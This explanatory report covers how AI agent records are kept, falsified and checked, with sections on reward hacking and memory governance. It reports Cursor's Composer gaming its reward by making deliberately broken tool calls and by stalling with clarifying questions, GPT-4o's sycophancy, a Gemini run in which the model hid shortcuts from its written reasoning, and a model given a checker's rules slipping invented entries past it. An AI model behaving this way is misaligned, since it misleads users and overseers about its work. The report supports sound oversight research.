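The audit began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the software only adds to, one of them with a checksum that the software computes itself. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, though no person rechecked this part of the audit. The audit left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

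To test whether a sealed record can be false, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph, which the model had not written, stating that "every test passes". The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

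Harnesses also lose information when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified program with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing, across 19 records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they came in a group and 14 because they contained an input it doesn't accept. The other 2 are unexplained.

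These records hide what the agent tried to do, which an auditor may need to know, although they hide no change to the computer because the refused calls never ran. The model saw the refusal during the run, but a system that writes its notes from the saved records afterwards would miss a useful lesson, that SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader with only the record could not tell whether it was misleading.

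### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can judge a record when the software doesn't guarantee that it is true. They used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, each with a fault to repair. Three models read the record of each run, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to identify the fault, list the agent's steps and quote the passages that supported each answer.

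A program then labelled every quoted passage by its author. It used a fixed rule for each record format to find the passage and look up who had written that part. The author could be:

- the agent, whose own words count as narration;
- the harness, when it files the output of a tool;
- someone outside the harness, who wrote the two extra files.

In one record, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message said "All checks pass". The program counts the tool's output as corroborated and the agent's message as narration. This standard is lenient because the harness could have altered the tool's output when recording it. Human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 passages, and in most of the other 18 they could not find the passage.

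The models also labelled their own evidence, so Dai and colleagues could compare the two sets of labels.

| Reader | Runs in which it named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence the program found corroborated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 46 |

The records were clearly useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. But all three models overestimated how well their answers were supported. Before a later set of runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude's overestimate would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. A model that reviews an agent's work may therefore reach the right verdict but misjudge which parts of the record deserve trust.

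The readers did worse at spotting tampering. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, reworded or added one message in each copy. Each reader saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether anyone had altered it. Twenty people did the same task, and three of them judged each copy.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered (of 115) | Clean copies it called altered (of 115) | Difference |
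|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 48 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| People, by majority | 42 | 11 | 31 |

Gemini's 98 is less impressive because it also flagged 48 clean records. Claude detected about half of the alterations with few false alarms, which makes it the most useful of the four. Dai and colleagues made the changes hard to spot, repairing their method five times until a model comparing the two copies side by side could barely identify the altered one, so clumsier tampering would be easier to catch.

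Missing entries were the hardest to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more honest records than incomplete ones. Both models did much better with the invented paragraph about passing tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when Claude was asked only to describe the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time. Stronger models may catch more invented text, but by Zhao's argument no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace.

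### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same run. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they watch those two places. The method has five steps:

1. A program on the only route between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. A monitor on the computer records every process that starts, the code it returns when it ends, and every file that changes.
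3. Both write to a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.
4. A program takes each message, tool call and tool result that passed between harness and model and looks for it in the harness's record. If it isn't there, the harness left it out.
5. The program then takes each item in the harness's record and looks for it in the ledger. If it isn't there, the harness invented or reworded it.

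The program also needs a short list of exemptions, because a harness sometimes legitimately writes text that it never sends to the model.

Suppose the agent in the three-server example read C's settings after sending the restart commands, but the harness dropped that step and added a reassuring sentence.

| Event | In the ledger | In the harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the restart command to A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Match |
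| The command returns "success" | Yes | Yes | Match |
| The agent reads C's settings and finds the old timeout | Yes | No | Left out |
| The agent reports that all three servers have the new timeout | No | Yes | Invented |

The strictest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules and exemptions before the runs began, and the program read each record without seeing another copy of it. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but these reports were correct because SWE-agent had lost those calls. To check that the rules weren't too forgiving, Dai and colleagues compared each record with a different task's ledger, and the program flagged every one.

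| Records | Omissions found | Rewordings found | Inventions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

Dai and colleagues did not use the DeepSeek records to write the rules for reading each format, but these records are weaker evidence about false alarms. With only the exemptions they had listed beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of the 37 contained a final tool result that the harness had saved but never sent back to the model. After Dai and colleagues added exemptions for such cases, the program flagged one clean record. On the last two harnesses, it flagged none of the 56 clean records under the rules fixed in advance. Its perfect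 score on omissions there depends on a later correction, because the original scoring script could not read one harness's files properly.

Someone who knows a checking program's rules can look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger, and it made 100 attempts to add an invented entry to a record. The program caught all 65 entries with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. A stricter version counted each occurrence only once. After a one-line repair, it stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

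The ledger delayed each model call by about a millisecond. It needs roughly as much storage as the records it checks, although the version Dai and colleagues built used nearly three times as much.

Simply giving the models the ledger helped little. In the main set of runs, the share in which they named the fault changed by two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues didn't ask models that had the ledger to look for alterations, so it might still help with that.

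### When both accounts agree

A second writer is most convincing when it isn't controlled by whoever controls the first. In these tests, one operator ran both the harness and the ledger, and Dai and colleagues assumed that operator was honest. A dishonest one could rewrite both accounts to match. The model supplier's own copy of the traffic gives some protection. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. On the two harnesses added later, the supplier returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. This protection disappears when one company both supplies the model and runs the agent, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents.

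In Zhao's example, different teams within the company run the mail gateway and the system that issues approvals. This separation helps the company check whether its agent's log is complete. A customer in a dispute with the company would still have to trust the company.

The position of the second writer matters too. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two kinds of log collector. One records events the harness reports, and the other copies model and tool calls as they pass through it. In both cases, the agent's tools can't reach the log or the signing key. But the first kind misses anything the harness doesn't report, so it can stop the agent from rewriting the log and still fail to catch a faulty harness.

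Even a well-placed observer sees only part of what happens. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The model traffic in the ledger then contained the same false result, so the two accounts agreed. The monitor on the computer still exposed the change, because the test process had returned a failure code. It caught the false result in all 11 runs that contained one and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. The return code is also the only evidence when a harness alters the last tool result of a run, because that result never goes back to the model. The code can show that a program failed, but not what the program printed.

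An agent that issues refunds or changes cloud servers acts mostly on other people's computers, which this monitor can't observe. The tests used only local programming tasks of seven minutes at most, so they don't show how well the method works for such an agent. One precaution is to give the passwords and keys for making changes to a single gateway, so that every change has to pass through it. Rhodes and Kang's assumption of a complete trace depends on such an arrangement, and it fails if anyone leaves a working key where the agent can find it.

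The most important limit is that a signed record of a false reply can still be accurate. In the first two rows of the three-server table, both accounts correctly record the restart command and the reply "success", but C never restarted. The ledger proves only that the harness reported the reply faithfully, so someone still has to check C and measure the failure rate.

### What signatures still protect

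Supporters of signed receipts can fairly reply that a signature isn't meant to prove that a record is true. In Toraman's draft, for example, even a receipt marked "executed" means only that the system sent the command or tried to. Another draft published through the IETF, for a record called the Agent Action Capsule, uses separate states for sending a command and observing its result.

Protection against later changes is also valuable. When a harness writes an entry, its operator seldom knows whether that entry will matter in a dispute. The operator has a reason to alter B's restart time only after the customer complains about the missed deadline, and by then a hash held elsewhere would expose the change. To deceive the customer, the operator would have had to plan it before the restart. Dai and colleagues rely on the same protection in their own ledger, which uses a hash chain and a public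 timestamp.

But the customer has to receive that hash. Under Toraman's draft, a checker without a signed statement of where the log ends must report that it can't tell whether the end is missing.

Emirdag's draft requires an outside custodian with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The custodian refuses to delete or reorder entries and checks that each new one continues the chain, which stops the operator from shortening the log later. But the operator still writes and signs every entry. The custodian can notice a missing number in the sequence but not an action that was never numbered, and it would have accepted aider's 28 false records.

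*Notarized Agents* comes closer to a second writer. The service that receives the agent's request signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that neither the agent nor its operator runs. The owner finds the receipts through the access token the agent used, so the operator can't hide a request by leaving it out of its own records. The method covers only services that agree to issue receipts, and a service can also sign a false one. Still, if the booking agency and the airline in the plane-ticket dispute had both signed the same order for a business-class seat, the customer would have good reason to believe that the agency had placed it.

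## What happens when the record is also the reward

Suppose the booking agency trained its agent on the airlines' signed receipts, with a reward for each booking that the customer never disputed. The agent could raise its score by choosing better flights, or by turning away people with complicated trips, who are more likely to complain. Every receipt would still be genuine and match a second writer's account, but the agency could no longer tell from the receipts how well the agent serves its customers.

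Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher score without doing more of what the developer wanted the score to measure. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that learns only through notes can develop a milder form of the problem if the harness keeps whichever notes went with good scores.

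### A new model every five hours

Cursor uses customers' reactions as rewards while they work. Its code editor includes an agent that runs on the company's own model, Composer. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the training cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
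2. The training system turns the responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own programming benchmark, to check that it hasn't become clearly worse at anything.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Training on records from an older version would be harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but finds it much harder to simulate users than computers.

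In a controlled trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before replies fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count, so how much these gains mattered to users is hard to tell.

SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, as The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported in August. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build and keeps its agent harness. The company does not seem to have published newer results for real-time RL.

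### Two ways around the reward

When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded every record that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it.

A simple set of rewards shows how that could happen. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1 (Cursor hasn't published its real values). On a hard task that the model completes 20% of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A discarded record counts as 0 because it doesn't change the weights. Training therefore makes proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, while nothing makes broken calls less likely. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, a proper attempt earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so training reinforces proper attempts.

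The discarded records also inflate the measured success rate. Suppose the agent receives 100 tasks and can complete 63 of the 70 easy ones and 6 of the 30 hard ones.

| Hard tasks with a broken call | Records kept | Tasks completed | Success rate in the kept records | Success rate for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 69 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 65% |
| 30 | 70 | 63 | 90% | 63% |

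A developer who looked only at the kept records would see a model improving from 69% to 90%, while its users got less done. The calculation assumes that the agent breaks calls on hard tasks at random. If it could pick out the ones it was going to fail, the measured rate would rise further.

Cursor now counts a broken call as a failure. In the example it would earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying.

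In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however often the model did it. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had left this alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, though they don't explain how.

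The share of edits that users keep would have been a poor warning, because it can rise when a model attempts only safe edits. In the three-server example, an agent rewarded for the share of its restart receipts that show success could similarly raise that share by no longer sending commands to C.

Fewer attempts can also be a real improvement. Cursor had earlier used live training on Tab, its autocomplete feature. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 over the same work and users would accept about 303. Users would get about the same amount of help with fewer interruptions, which is what many programmers want. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the amount of help had grown by more than a quarter. To tell whether an agent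 is helping more or just attempting less, a developer needs the number of attempts as well as the share that succeeded, and has to count the tasks where the agent attempted nothing.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking than simulation does, because the model can exploit a flaw in any part of the system, from the way it collects data to the rules that turn reactions into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, with no check outside the benchmark. Real users are trying to finish their work and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that gets more of it is better by definition, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" on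 the training system.

Some of Cursor's experience with simulations supports this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says models sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the environment where a model is trained and the one where it is used.

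The defence depends on users being able to see whether they got what they wanted. A programmer notices quickly when the agent keeps asking questions or the code doesn't run, but is much less likely to notice a security hole, a test that checks the wrong thing or a file that the agent never opened. Most Composer users react to a suggested edit within an hour, usually long before such faults show up. An edit with a security hole can look like a success for months. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will then judge a finished result. That should help with faults that show in the result, but a false report of a complete review could still please the user.

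The editing problem is also weaker support for the defence than it first appears. An exploit can serve as a bug report only if somebody notices it, and Cursor noticed this one by tracking how often the model edited code, a measurement that was not part of the reward.

### When users approve of a worse model

Users can also dislike a correct answer. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a blog post, describes a reviewing agent that gets a thumbs-down for finding a real bug in someone's code and a calendar agent that gets one for correctly reporting no free slot before Friday. These are illustrations, and the post has no data on how often this happens, but OpenAI has described a real case in which ratings of this kind contributed to a worse model.

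On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI released the changes together, its account can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

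OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training.

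Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company chose the good results over their impressions and released the model. By that Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating records whether someone liked a reply when they read it, not the later harm if the reply encouraged a bad decision. ChatGPT was mostly giving advice, whereas a coding agent's work can fail in ways its user soon notices, so Cursor's users probably correct more errors than ChatGPT's did. But OpenAI's trial also used reactions from real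 people, and those reactions were still misleading.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also read the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem, because it often reveals shortcuts, such as special code that passes a test without solving the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too, making this record part of the reward.

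According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the change looks like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

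| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The total number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter after training, and the number of hidden ones quadrupled. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have found 80 shortcuts, down from 89, and might have concluded that the training was working. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and been even more reassured.

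In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

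Training penalised the shortcuts the model mentioned, so it favoured the ones the model didn't mention. This could happen without the model planning any deception. Similarly, an agent that loses points for admitting in its final report that a restart failed could learn to leave out such admissions.

### Keeping some records for review only

A developer can avoid spoiling every record by using some for rewards and reserving the rest for people to check what the training has done. Cursor discovered the problem with questions from its count of how often the model edits code, which did not affect rewards at the time. Google treats written reasoning similarly.

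The review set needs a different kind of evidence from the records used for reward. A random fifth of the same records isn't enough, because a model that has learned to please users pleases them in every session, including the ones the developer withheld. For a coding agent, an expert could inspect a few edits for security faults, or the developer could compare the agent's reports with a ledger kept by a second writer. For the three servers, the developer could reward the agent on the overall failure rate and keep the settings on each server for review.

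Withholding records from training makes learning slower or weaker. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from users as noisy even when the data comes from the current model, and they need large batches to make progress. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so withholding 20% of them raises the noise by about 12%, and withholding half raises it by about 41%.

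A developer can lose more than that by giving up a whole kind of evidence. At the start of Google's run, the model's reasoning openly mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so penalizing those mentions would have been an easy way to find and discourage most of the shortcuts. Google gives up that training signal to keep the reasoning useful to reviewers. Expert inspections are expensive, and a developer who has paid for them will want to train on them too.

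Developers can recover some of the loss by repairing the reward when a review turns up a fault, without scoring the reviewed record itself. Cursor did this when it started counting broken calls as failures. But the number of broken calls then becomes part of the reward, so it is no longer an independent check and reviewers need another.

Even a record that never enters the reward can lose its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time. If a developer tests twenty bad versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To reduce this risk, the developer can change the test regularly or keep a second one for occasional use.

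Reviewers also need the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, but the company relied on the ratings and went ahead with the release. Afterwards, it committed to blocking a release over evidence of bad behaviour, even when the user trials look good.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes preparations for a time when reading a model's reasoning no longer reveals what the model is doing. The team would then probably rely more on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model without assuming it can be trusted. Until then, developers have to keep the reasoning out of the reward in practice as well as in policy. If the training software has permission to read the review records, a mistake can turn them into a reward.

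## Who may write, read, correct and delete the records

An operator has to set permissions for everyone who handles the records and for the training software. The audit log needs different rules from the agent's memory. The log is evidence, so nobody should be able to change an old entry. Anyone who finds an error adds a new entry that points to the old one. The memory holds advice that the agent will follow, so a wrong note must no longer reach the agent, but reviewers should still be able to see it.

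### Rights for each party

Research offers little guidance on who should be able to write, read, correct or delete the records. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and found the field weak on day-to-day governance, protecting memory and withdrawing permissions. The division below is one reasonable arrangement. It lets each party add what it is in a position to know but doesn't let any party remove evidence of its mistakes on its own.

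| Party | May add | May read | May correct | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Predictions, reports and proposed notes, through the harness | Results of its own work, approved notes | Proposes changes to notes | Nothing |
| Harness | Tool calls, results and times | What it needs to run the agent | Adds a correcting entry | Nothing |
| Operated system | Receipts and telemetry | Requests sent to it | Issues a new receipt | Nothing |
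| Verifier | Verdicts and the evidence for them | The task, the result and the raw records | Adds a new verdict | Nothing |
| Operator | Approvals, rules and corrections | Everything, with a log of each access | Withdraws notes, adds correcting entries | Expired or legally erasable content, with a second person's approval |
| Outside auditor | Findings | Everything relevant to the audit | Adds a finding | Nothing |
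| Person whose data appears | Objections | Data about themselves | Asks the operator to correct it | Asks the operator to erase it |

The agent should not write to the log directly. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the harness write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They keep the log in a store that the agent can't change.

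A separate store also protects the log when the harness undoes some of the agent's steps. Suppose a person approves one refund, the agent pays it, and the harness then rewinds the conversation to before the payment. If the payment was recorded only in the conversation, the approval now looks unused and the agent may pay again. The separate store should therefore count how often the agent has used each approval.

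A verifier needs to read the raw records because the agent's summary may be wrong. The verifier should not write the notes it approves. An auditor should not edit the log, or they would later be auditing their own work.

The operator's rights are the hardest to limit, because the operator can usually rewrite the log undetected unless someone outside holds a hash of it or a second writer keeps a separate record. Shah and Kathrotia's design is not meant to prevent this. Inside the company, it helps to log each time staff open the records and to require two people from different teams for a deletion.

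An agent can still do much of the upkeep of its own memory. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) describes eight months of work with Claude Code on a software project of 633,000 lines. After each session, a program extracts possible notes about decisions made and approaches that failed. The agent usually sorts them, and Helwig reviews its choices in batches. The confirmed memory took in 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 failed approaches, less than a third of the total. Helwig sees the high rejection rate as the purpose of the review, since a memory that accepts everything fills with noise. No independent reviewer checked whether the rejections were correct.

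At the start of each session, eleven fixed checks, rather than the agent itself, assess whether the agent's memory is working. They test things such as whether the search index is up to date and whether each maintenance script has run. Every script leaves an entry when it runs, so a missing entry reveals one that has stopped. Between 2 July and 30 August, the scripts ran 78,933 times and recorded 85 failures, 84 of them in the first three weeks. This is good evidence that such monitoring is practical, but it doesn't show whether the memory improved the work, because Helwig had no comparable project without it.

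### Should an agent read records about itself?

An agent has to read about its failures to learn from them, and detail helps. In the banking experiment, corrections raised the agent's success rate much more than verdicts alone did. But the agent can also learn from a review record what reviewers look for. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of their checking program, it found a way to get 35 invented entries past the program.

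The operator can let the agent read what went wrong but not how the reviewers found it. For the three servers, the agent should learn that server C still has the old timeout. It doesn't need to know that reviewers inspect the settings of a few servers every Friday, or how large a discrepancy they ignore.

This separation will weaken over time. If reviewers check only settings, all their corrections will concern settings, and a model that reads a hundred of them could work out what they check. To make this harder, reviewers can choose some cases at random, vary what they inspect and hold back some findings. The agent can't learn from findings they hold back, so they should not withhold a fault that could hurt someone if the agent repeated it.

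Privacy is another reason to limit which records an agent can read. An agent helping one customer doesn't need another customer's records, even if they contain a useful lesson, because the operator can give it the lesson without the other customer's details.

### What each entry should contain

Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every transfer, meaning any movement of content between the model's context, the saved conversation, the memory and the outside world. Storing a note is a transfer, and so is shortening a long conversation into a summary. Each record has six parts:

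1. The kind of transfer, the step and session, the time and the hash of the previous record.
2. Who or what acted, who is responsible, and which permission or approval covered the action.
3. The inputs, with a hash of each and labels for how trustworthy and how confidential it is.
4. The outputs, with the same details and a pointer to any full text held elsewhere.
5. The checks that ran, their results, and the user's instructions that still apply.
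6. For actions and reversals, identifiers for the matching saved states of the files, conversation, memory and model server.

The links between inputs and outputs matter most for tracing a mistake. In 120 test runs with deliberate faults, the full records led to the exact step where the fault began 98.3% of the time. This fell to 48.3% without those links, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and they have not yet tested the system on live production work.

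A memory note needs much of the same information. In the three-server example, records 1 to 3 are the restart receipts for servers A, B and C. Record 4 is a monitoring program's reading of C's settings, and record 5 contains the failure rates on all three servers. The note below states the lesson drawn from these five records.

| Field | Record 3 | Note N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | C: new timeout written, restart failed | "The longer timeout reduces failed requests on servers that have restarted with it" |
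| Source | Server C's receipt, filed by the harness | Draft by the operations agent |
| Evidence | Hash of the receipt | Records 1 to 5 |
| Verification status | Outcome claim; record 4 later confirms it | Supported by one comparison; untested in heavy traffic |
| Responsible identity | Operations agent, for the platform team | Engineer on duty, who approved the note |
| Policy version | Rules for system changes, version 7 | Rules for memory, version 3 |
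| Time | 1 December, 14:09 | 1 December, 16:30 |
| Expiry | Keep until at least 1 June | Recheck by 31 December, or sooner if the database changes |

The policy version lets an auditor judge the restart by the rules in force that day, even if the company has since changed them. The company must keep the record as evidence until the record's expiry date. The note has its own expiry date, after which its advice may no longer be true.

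A model can easily lose these fields when it merges or rewrites notes. A customer's remark that "large refunds usually go through" might become the note "large refunds are allowed", with no record that a customer said it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system lost limits of this kind. Storing a label for the source's authority with each note stopped the unauthorised actions that had followed. In the experiments with invented facts, however, source labels did not reliably stop models from copying false notes. The harness should therefore act on the fields itself, for example by withholding an expired note.

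The records take up little storage space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate 512 bytes per record, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte, or roughly 94 terabytes over six months. These figures exclude the full text of conversations and documents, which is stored separately. Archiving full screenshots for a thousand transfers takes far more space, between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes.

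### Withdrawing a lesson

Suppose that on 10 December the monitoring team finds a fault in the failure counters on A and B. The counters had missed most errors after the restarts. The true failure rate was 3.8%, not 0.9%, so the longer timeout had barely helped.

By now the agent has written other notes and changed another group of servers. The correction goes through five steps:

1. The monitoring team adds record 9, which gives the right figures and marks record 5 as superseded. Record 5 stays in the log because it helps explain what the agent did next.
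2. A program finds every note that cites record 5, then every note that cites those notes, and continues until it finds no more.
3. The harness immediately stops supplying all of these notes to the agent.
4. A reviewer checks each note against the evidence that remains. Some notes go for good, and others return in a new version.
5. The program lists any actions that relied on the withdrawn notes, so that someone can decide whether to reverse them.

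| Item | Based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N1: the longer timeout reduces failures | Records 1 to 5 | Withdrawn |
| N2: server C still has the old timeout | Records 3 and 4 | Unaffected |
| N3: use the longer timeout on the payment servers | N1 | Withdrawn |
| N4: check the timeout first when the database is slow | N1 and a report on an earlier outage | Rewritten from the outage report alone |
| Change to the payment servers | N3 | Sent to the engineer in charge |

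Correcting record 5 alone would leave N1 and N3 in use. In experiments for *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting a source fact but not the conclusion drawn from it cut the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%. The same paper explains why some dependent notes, such as N4, survive. If either of two facts is enough to support a conclusion, the conclusion still holds when only one turns out to be false.

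*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes the order used here. The system first withdraws everything that might be affected, then rebuilds it and restores only the versions that pass a check. During the repair, the agent loses some good advice but can't act on bad advice.

The program should follow citations rather than search for similar wording. N1 and N2 both concern the timeout on the same servers, so a search could easily withdraw N2 along with N1. *PACMI* (2026) stores links between each piece of evidence, the notes it supports and the decisions that used them, so the system can leave a similar but unrelated note alone.

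Withdrawing N3 does not undo the change to the payment servers. *MemTX* (2026) marks tool actions in advance as reversible or not, then orders a compensating step for the reversible ones and logs the others as lasting effects. Like every method of this kind, it can't repair a note whose origin nobody recorded. If the agent had read N1 but not cited it in N3, N3 would stay in memory.

Some notes become wrong even though the records contain no errors. For example, the company might start counting very slow replies as failures, and "failure rate" in every older note would no longer match the current definition. *MemShift* (2026) therefore records which version of a definition a note relied on, along with the note's writer and the number of source events behind it. A program can then detect that the note is out of date, but a model still has to write the new one and may make mistakes.

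New evidence can also contradict a note without citing it. In *TRACE* (2026), a model first searches broadly for possible conflicts, then a verifier checks each one against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can cancel a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so they can miss a conflict.

### Five ways to handle a new claim

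The agent also has to decide what to do with ordinary updates. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, allow five actions and divide the memory into accepted facts, pending claims, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims. Applied to server C, the actions would work like this:

| Action | When to use it | What happens to the claim |
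|---|---|---|
| Append | The memory has no note on C's timeout | Accepted |
| Revise | A new reading shows that C has restarted with the new timeout | Accepted; the old note moves to the history |
| Ignore | The claim repeats an accepted note | Discarded |
| Reject | Someone reports that C restarted, but its settings show otherwise | Kept in the history as rejected |
| Defer | Someone reports that C restarted, but nobody has checked | Kept as pending |

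Rejecting a claim and deferring it both leave the accepted facts unchanged, so a test that only asked the agent for C's current timeout would not show which had happened. But only a deferred claim still needs to be checked.

The model chooses the action and the note it affects, and a fixed program makes the change. The model therefore can't erase the old version when revising a note, but it can still choose the wrong action or note. On a test set of 542 updates, mostly about people and their conversations, Xiao and colleagues' trained system produced exactly the right memory 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the next-best method. Of the records it newly accepted or revised, 25.3% should not have been among the accepted facts. Errors also accumulated over 200 successive updates, though more slowly than with the other methods.

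All the systems in that comparison ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so current models may do much better. But at these error rates, an agent should not be able to accept an important note until someone else has checked it.

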